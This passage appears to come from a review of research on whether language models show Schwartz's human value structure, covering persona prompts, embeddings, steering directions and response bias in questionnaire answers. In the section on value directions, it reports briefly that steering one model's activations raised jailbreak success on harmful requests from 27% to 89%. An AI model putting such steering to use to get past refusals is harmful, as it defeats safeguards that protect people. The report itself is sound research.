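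The models differed greatly in this condition. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with only the filled-in questionnaire (0.68) than with only the value prompt (0.66). Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 with the value prompt to 0.17 with the questionnaire, and Llama 3 8B fell from 0.51 to 0.18. Some models can therefore infer a person's likely behaviour from questionnaire answers alone, while others depend heavily on an explicit label. The experiment did not test whether the values would form a circle without such a label.

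The charge of circularity is therefore only partly right. Anchors from all around the circle guarantee that the simulated persons' priorities differ along both axes, whereas a human survey has to discover such differences. But the anchors do not determine which values end up next to each other.

### Controls that would separate the prompt from the model

A simple check is to remove the named value's own score from each run before calculating the correlations. The near-repetition between an anchor and its own questionnaire items could then no longer contribute to the results. If a model's scores follow the sine-shaped curve, the correlations would change little. With ten anchors, the correlation between neighbouring values would fall from 0.81 to 0.69, and opposite values would still correlate at −1.

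Randomly reassigning the anchor labels after the models have answered is of limited use. It should flatten the anchored-score curve, but it leaves the map unchanged because the correlations do not use the labels. A better test would shuffle the prompts themselves, for example by pairing the name of power with the definition of universalism. Researchers could then tell from the answers whether the model relies more on the name or on the definition.

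Anchors unrelated to values would test whether the circle depends on the researchers' choice of population. The names Rozen and colleagues used are close to such anchors, since a title and a surname do not state any priority. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemma 2 9B's map matched the human one almost as well with names as with value anchors, so for this model the circle does not depend on naming values. Gemini 1.0 Pro did as well as Gemma with value anchors but much worse with names, so its good result could depend entirely on the value anchors. A larger set of neutral anchors, such as favourite foods or musical instruments, would show which kind of model is more common.

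Prompts that combine opposing values would test whether a model represents conflict between values or only the similarity of neighbours. Researchers could tell the model to answer as someone who prizes both power and universalism, then repeat this for the other four opposing pairs. If the model simply raised its ratings of the two named values, opposites would correlate at +1 and all other pairs at −0.25, the reverse of what the theory predicts for opposites. If it instead rated one of the two values above the other, its answers would show a conflict even though the prompt asked it to prize both.

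A final comparison would use no simulated person. Software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning could compare each anchor phrase with each questionnaire item and use the similarity as the item's score. If the resulting map had a disparity near 0.15, knowing which words and ideas go together would be enough to produce the anchored results. A much worse map would suggest that the models also use knowledge about how people's priorities conflict, because opposing values can be close in meaning. For instance, power and conformity both involve obedience, but power involves demanding it from others.

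## Whether a recovered circle shows values held or values understood

Saying that a language model has human-like values can mean that it knows how values relate to one another, that it can play people whose values fit together, or that it has priorities of its own. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model has learned which values go together and which conflict. | Relations between values inside the model match those in human answers, even for wording absent from its training data. |
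| Simulation | The model can answer as people whose priorities fit together. | The simulated persons' answers form the circle across question formats and conversations, and match their behaviour. |
| Own priorities | With no role to play, the model consistently favours some values when values conflict. | Its answers survive rewording and agree with the choices it makes in actual tasks. |

A model could meet one of these standards and fail the others. It might correctly identify which values conflict but fail to stay in its role once a conversation starts, as phi-4 seems to do on the Flowers Team's leaderboard. Its priorities might also be stable without forming Schwartz's circle. Schwartz derived his values partly from people's biological needs, which a model does not have.

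Lin argues that more ambitious claims need more evidence, and sorts evidence about what a score means into five kinds: the content of the test, the process that produces the answers, the internal structure of the answers, their relations to other measures and to behaviour, and the consequences of using the scores. A value circle is evidence about internal structure only. Lin also cites a stricter condition, that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score. To show that a questionnaire meets this condition for a model's own priorities, a researcher would have to show that something in the model works as a priority and that the answers depend on it.

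### A circle without respondents

The best evidence for the knowledge claim comes from a study in which nobody answered the questionnaire. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes for texts, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Their best model, Linq-Embed-Mistral, has about 7 billion parameters and turns each PVQ-RR item into 4,096 numbers. They averaged the numbers for the male and female versions of each item, then treated each of the 4,096 positions as if it were a person who had rated all 57 items. The rest of the analysis was the same as for human answers, with 19 value scores and 171 correlations between them.

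Embeddings rarely produce the negative correlations that the theory needs between conflicting values. All the items are English sentences about what is important to someone, so even items about opposite values have similar embeddings. Earlier researchers had retrained a model on sentence pairs labelled as contradictory, or had ignored the signs of the correlations. Pellert and colleagues used a simpler method. They subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each item's embedding, which leaves only what distinguishes that item from the rest of the questionnaire. On a personality questionnaire, this widened the range of Linq-Embed-Mistral's correlations from 0.23 to 0.92.

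The subtraction is a form of centring, so it would produce some negative correlations even from random numbers. The test is therefore whether the negative correlations fall between values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

The correlations between values in the embeddings largely match those found in people. The 171 correlations from the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with those from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups, which explains 55% of the variance. Items for the same value also agreed well, with an average reliability of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for people and −0.05 for random numbers.

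The map recovered from language model answers had a congruence with the human map of 0.88 on the first dimension and 0.82 on the second. Nearly all of the 49 cultural groups matched the human map more closely on both dimensions. Pellert and colleagues describe their results as on par with human data, which is true of reliability but not of the map.

The two coefficients imply an overall match of about 0.85, which gives a rough Procrustes disparity of 0.28 (1 − 0.85²). This is lower than the averages that Rozen and colleagues found with names, demographic details or generated personas (0.36 to 0.40), but higher than the 0.15 for value anchoring. The wording of the items therefore contains enough information to reproduce the circle more closely than most simulated populations do, but not as closely as the anchored ones.

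Memorisation could explain part of this result, since the PVQ-RR is freely available online. Pellert and colleagues doubt that it matters much, because they did not tell the models the study's aim and their best model is of moderate size. But a model trained on many texts that group the items by value could represent them as related without being told the aim. Newly written items, like the unpublished scale that Chulvi and colleagues gave to GPT-4o, would be a better test.

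Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl had earlier looked for the circle in the words ChatGPT uses, in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023). They asked gpt-3.5-turbo to elaborate on each PVQ-RR item five times, which gave 285 texts, and repeated this with definitions of the values and with the values' names alone. They counted how often words from a dictionary of 1,068 value-related terms appeared. In the texts based on items, words for the value the item was meant to measure always outnumbered words for any other value.

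The maps based on these counts recovered only one axis of the circle well. Congruence with the theoretical layout was 0.83 to 0.92 on the first dimension but 0.41 to 0.53 on the second. Universalism landed near conformity and security, and self-direction and hedonism swapped places. Fischer and colleagues also report an overall similarity of 0.92 to 0.93. This is higher than the figures for either dimension, so it probably comes from the more lenient version of the coefficient, which compares the distances between points.

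### Value directions inside the models

Embeddings show that the relations between values can be read from text, but not that a chatbot uses those relations when it writes. Two studies looked for the relations in activations, the numbers a model computes at each stage of processing a text. The difference between the activations for replies that express a value and those for replies that do not gives a direction for that value. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, should make the model express the value more.

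*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares the values a model expresses spontaneously with those it expresses on instruction. Han and colleagues gave several models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots. The models answered once without a value instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply expressed the value. This gave each value a spontaneous direction and a prompted direction, which they separated into a shared axis and a difference axis.

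The ten shared axes grouped by higher-order value, and two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among them, compared with about 22% expected for ten unrelated directions. Prompted directions differed from spontaneous ones in much the same way for every value, and the difference axes did not form the circle. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along this common difference, jailbreaks succeeded on 89% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 27%. The difference therefore seems to be a general tendency to obey instructions, while knowledge of how values relate seems to be common to both prompted and spontaneous expression.

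The fit to Schwartz's circle is harder to judge. Han and colleagues report an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four higher-order values. If this R² is one minus the Procrustes disparity, four randomly placed points would average 0.5, so the result is only a little better than chance. They also report a statistically significant match for all ten values, which is a more demanding test.

Han and colleagues call the spontaneous directions intrinsic values. A direction shows how replies that express a value, such as power, differ from replies that do not, but it does not show what the model prefers. A model could have a clear direction for power and still choose benevolence almost every time the two conflict.

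Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, found that whether the circle appears depends on how researchers extract the directions. They built a set of about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer. The set covers Schwartz's 19 values and an added one for objectivity. They extracted directions from Qwen3.5-9B with seven methods, using 200 questions per value. Four methods compare activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three search for a change that makes the model prefer the answer that expresses the value.

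The table shows the rank correlation, across all 190 pairs of values, between how similar the two values' directions are and how close the values sit on Schwartz's circle. The base model was trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version was then trained further as an assistant.

| Method | How it finds a direction | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | compares activations | 0.51 | 0.33 |
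| CAA | compares activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | compares activations | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | compares activations | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| None (raw activations) | – | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BiPO | searches for an effect on answers | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | searches for an effect on answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | searches for an effect on answers | 0.03 | −0.06 |

The methods that search for an effect steered the target value about as well as the other methods did, although the directions they found barely reflected the circle. Researchers can therefore make a model express one value without drawing on what it has learned about how that value relates to others.

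Abootorabi and colleagues also steered the model towards each value and measured how its answers about the other 19 changed. With the methods that compare activations, steering tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, which is the most direct evidence that models can use the relations between values when they choose answers. With the other three methods, the effects hardly followed the circle.

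The best correlation, 0.51, is moderate, and some of it may come from the data, because many of the source arguments express several values and neighbouring values could share examples. The correlations fell when Abootorabi and colleagues gave priority to arguments with a single value label, but the gap between the two kinds of method remained. Every method gave a weaker circle in the instruction-tuned model, so if training as an assistant gives a model its own priorities, it does not seem to do so by strengthening Schwartz's structure.

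### The argument against inferring held values

These findings support an argument that a circle in a model's answers is no evidence that the model holds values:

1. Models learn from text how human values relate to one another.
2. This knowledge, together with a cue about a person's priorities, is enough to produce the circle across simulated persons.
3. In the studies with the clearest circles, the prompt supplied the cue.
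4. A result is evidence for one explanation over another only if that explanation makes the result more likely.
5. The circle is about as likely whether or not the model has priorities of its own, so it is no evidence that it does.

The embeddings and activations strongly support the premise about learning. The premise that knowledge is enough rests mainly on value anchoring, where a model rates values lower the farther they are from the value in the prompt. Similar wording probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because anchored populations match the human map better than the item embeddings do. But the rest of the pattern could also come from knowledge, such as knowledge of which choices people find hard to combine.

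Value anchoring gives the model a cue about which values to prioritize. It is less clear that names do, since they do not state a priority. Gemma 2 9B produced a good circle from names alone. It may have inferred likely priorities from the names, in which case the prompt did contain a cue, but nobody has tested this.

A model's own strong priorities could even make it worse at producing the circle. If they influenced every role it played, the simulated people would be more alike, leaving less variation in their answers to correlate.

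The argument therefore holds for simulated populations. It does not show that models lack priorities or directly apply to a circle that appears without any persona. The evidence for such a circle is still weak. In the free-text study by Ye and colleagues, opposing values barely conflicted on average, and the model that scored the texts may have contributed to the pattern.

### People also know what the values mean

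One could reply that the same argument would count against people. Someone filling in a questionnaire might consult their own motives for the first few items and then use the meanings of the words to keep the remaining answers consistent. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007) raised this possibility in *Basic human values*, long before anyone gave the questionnaires to chatbots.

People know enough about what values mean to roughly reproduce Schwartz's circle without reporting their own values. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (2018), Coelho, Hanel and colleagues asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to judge what values mean rather than how important they are. In one of the seven studies, 109 psychology students rated the similarity of all 120 possible pairs of 16 values, such as wealth and social justice. Other participants sorted values into piles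 or arranged them in space. The resulting maps broadly agreed with Schwartz's circle.

Pakizeh and colleagues used response times to test whether meaning explains the circle's whole structure. In their first experiment, 44 students rated the importance of two values in quick succession. They rated the second value faster when it was close to or opposite the first on the circle than when it was moderately far away. In the second experiment, 52 students chose the more important value of each pair, and they took longest when the values were similar. In a third experiment, similarity of meaning did not explain the effects of compatible and conflicting motives.

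Coelho and colleagues report that, in the same research, the judged similarity in meaning between two values correlated at only −0.26 with the difference between their importance ratings, so it accounted for about 7% of the variance in those differences. This figure is not comparable with the 55% from the item embeddings, because the 55% concerns correlations averaged over many thousands of people, which contain far less noise.

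The experiments make it unlikely that human answers reflect vocabulary alone. They are less conclusive about held values, because a person could associate ambition with loyalty in memory without caring much about either. The main evidence that people hold values is that they act on them, often giving something up to do so. The reply is therefore right that a circle in questionnaire answers does not prove that people hold values either, but there is much more evidence from behaviour for people than for language models.

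Meaning and motivation are hard to separate completely. People write about situations where ambition and loyalty support each other or conflict, so a model that learns from these texts also learns something about human motives. The embeddings may have captured part of the structure that Schwartz found in people.

### What knowledge leaves unexplained

A second reply is that knowledge alone can't explain the difference between prompts. Each model in Rozen and colleagues' experiment had the same knowledge under every prompt, yet the circle was largely missing without a persona and clear with value anchoring. If knowing how values relate automatically shaped the answers, the circle would have appeared with both prompts.

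Anchoring made the respondents differ and gave each one a point of view. To produce the circle, a model has to work out what someone who prizes power would think of humility and 17 other values. Embeddings of the items can't do this because they don't represent a respondent's point of view. The anchored results therefore support the simulation claim as well as the knowledge claim. They do not support a claim about the model's own priorities, because the point of view came from the prompt.

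Tests of those priorities have to compare questionnaire answers with what models do elsewhere. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* did this with eight models. On the PVQ-40, the value an item belongs to explained 53% of the variance in its score on average, so the models rated items for the same value similarly. The study then measured how likely the models were to produce various replies to everyday questions, each associated with certain values, and found no such grouping in these probabilities. The grouping reappeared weakly when people's ratings of the same replies replaced the models' probabilities, so the replies did contain some value structure.

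One explanation is that models recognise the wording of questionnaire items and answer accordingly. However, the probability of a reply depends on its style and length as well as the values it expresses, which could hide a real preference.

Other comparisons have also found weak correlations between the values models express and their responses in other tasks. In its review of earlier work, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes the STONIC study, which compared models' PVQ-40 answers with their free-text responses to situations. The median rank correlation within a model was 0.04. *GYROval* also reports that Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task.

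Yehudai and colleagues found closer links between values and behaviour when prompts named and defined a value, but they measured both with questionnaires. Models may therefore be better at describing how a person with given values behaves than at behaving consistently themselves. Better evidence would come from tasks that require a model to give up one goal to achieve another, with no indication that researchers are measuring its values.

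### Response bias in models' answers

Lin calls a statistical pattern in a model's output a "measurement phantom" when researchers mistake it for a psychological trait. One possible source is response bias, a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the question. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) reports the often-cited result that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9–16% for people. This result concerns personality rather than values.

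Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, some items are worded in the trait's direction, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and others are reversed, such as "I keep my cool". If m is the middle of the scale, θ the respondent's trait and b the respondent's bias, the expected average answers are

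ordinary items: θ + b

reversed items: 2m − θ + b.

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages across respondents, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For people, ρ was between −0.82 and −0.69 on the five traits, so bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. For models, ρ was between +0.61 and +0.81, so bias accounts for 81% to 90%. These shares cover only systematic differences between respondents, not random variation from item to item.

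The same formula shows what such a bias would do to the circle. Suppose the models' true values form an ideal circle, but bias accounts for 85% of the systematic variation in each uncentred score. A true correlation r then becomes 0.85 + 0.15r. Neighbouring values correlate at 0.97 and opposites at 0.70, so the correlations no longer show any conflict between values. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in 17 models, whose questionnaire answers gave positive correlations between nearly all values.

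The map keeps its shape, however, because the usual conversion of correlations into distances shrinks every distance to 39% of its true length, and Procrustes analysis corrects for size. If the bias shifts all of a model's answers equally, centring also removes it entirely. A simple preference for high numbers therefore can't create the circle on a map or explain its absence. More complicated biases could distort the circle, such as a tendency for a model's ratings to cluster at the top of the scale. The centred questionnaire scores in Ye and colleagues' study still did not fit the theory, so a simple bias can't have been the only problem there.

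Meyer and colleagues tested each model without a persona at temperature 0, so their result mainly concerns studies that treat different models as respondents. In a simulated population, one model answers for every persona, and a bias that is the same for all of them adds no variation. Meyer and colleagues studied personality and risk-taking, and leave open whether the result extends to other domains.

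They also found that, across 29 scales and tasks, models' answers to different items agreed less the more evenly a test mixed ordinary and reversed items, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. On tests with few or no reversed items, models had reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.96, but on balanced tests their answers to different items hardly agreed. The PVQ has no reversed items, because every portrait describes something the person finds important. The high reliabilities that Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found for four chatbots may therefore partly reflect how high each chatbot's ratings were overall.

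The bias was smaller in more capable models. Its average size was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones such as GPT-5.4. It was 0.09 for the average human profile, in which individual biases largely cancel out.

Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale for half the items as a remedy, though they have not tested it. On the PVQ-RR, 6 would mean "very much like me" for some portraits and "not like me at all" for others. On the reversed items, a model that answered according to the content would give low numbers to the values it had rated highly, while a model biased toward high numbers would still give high ones.
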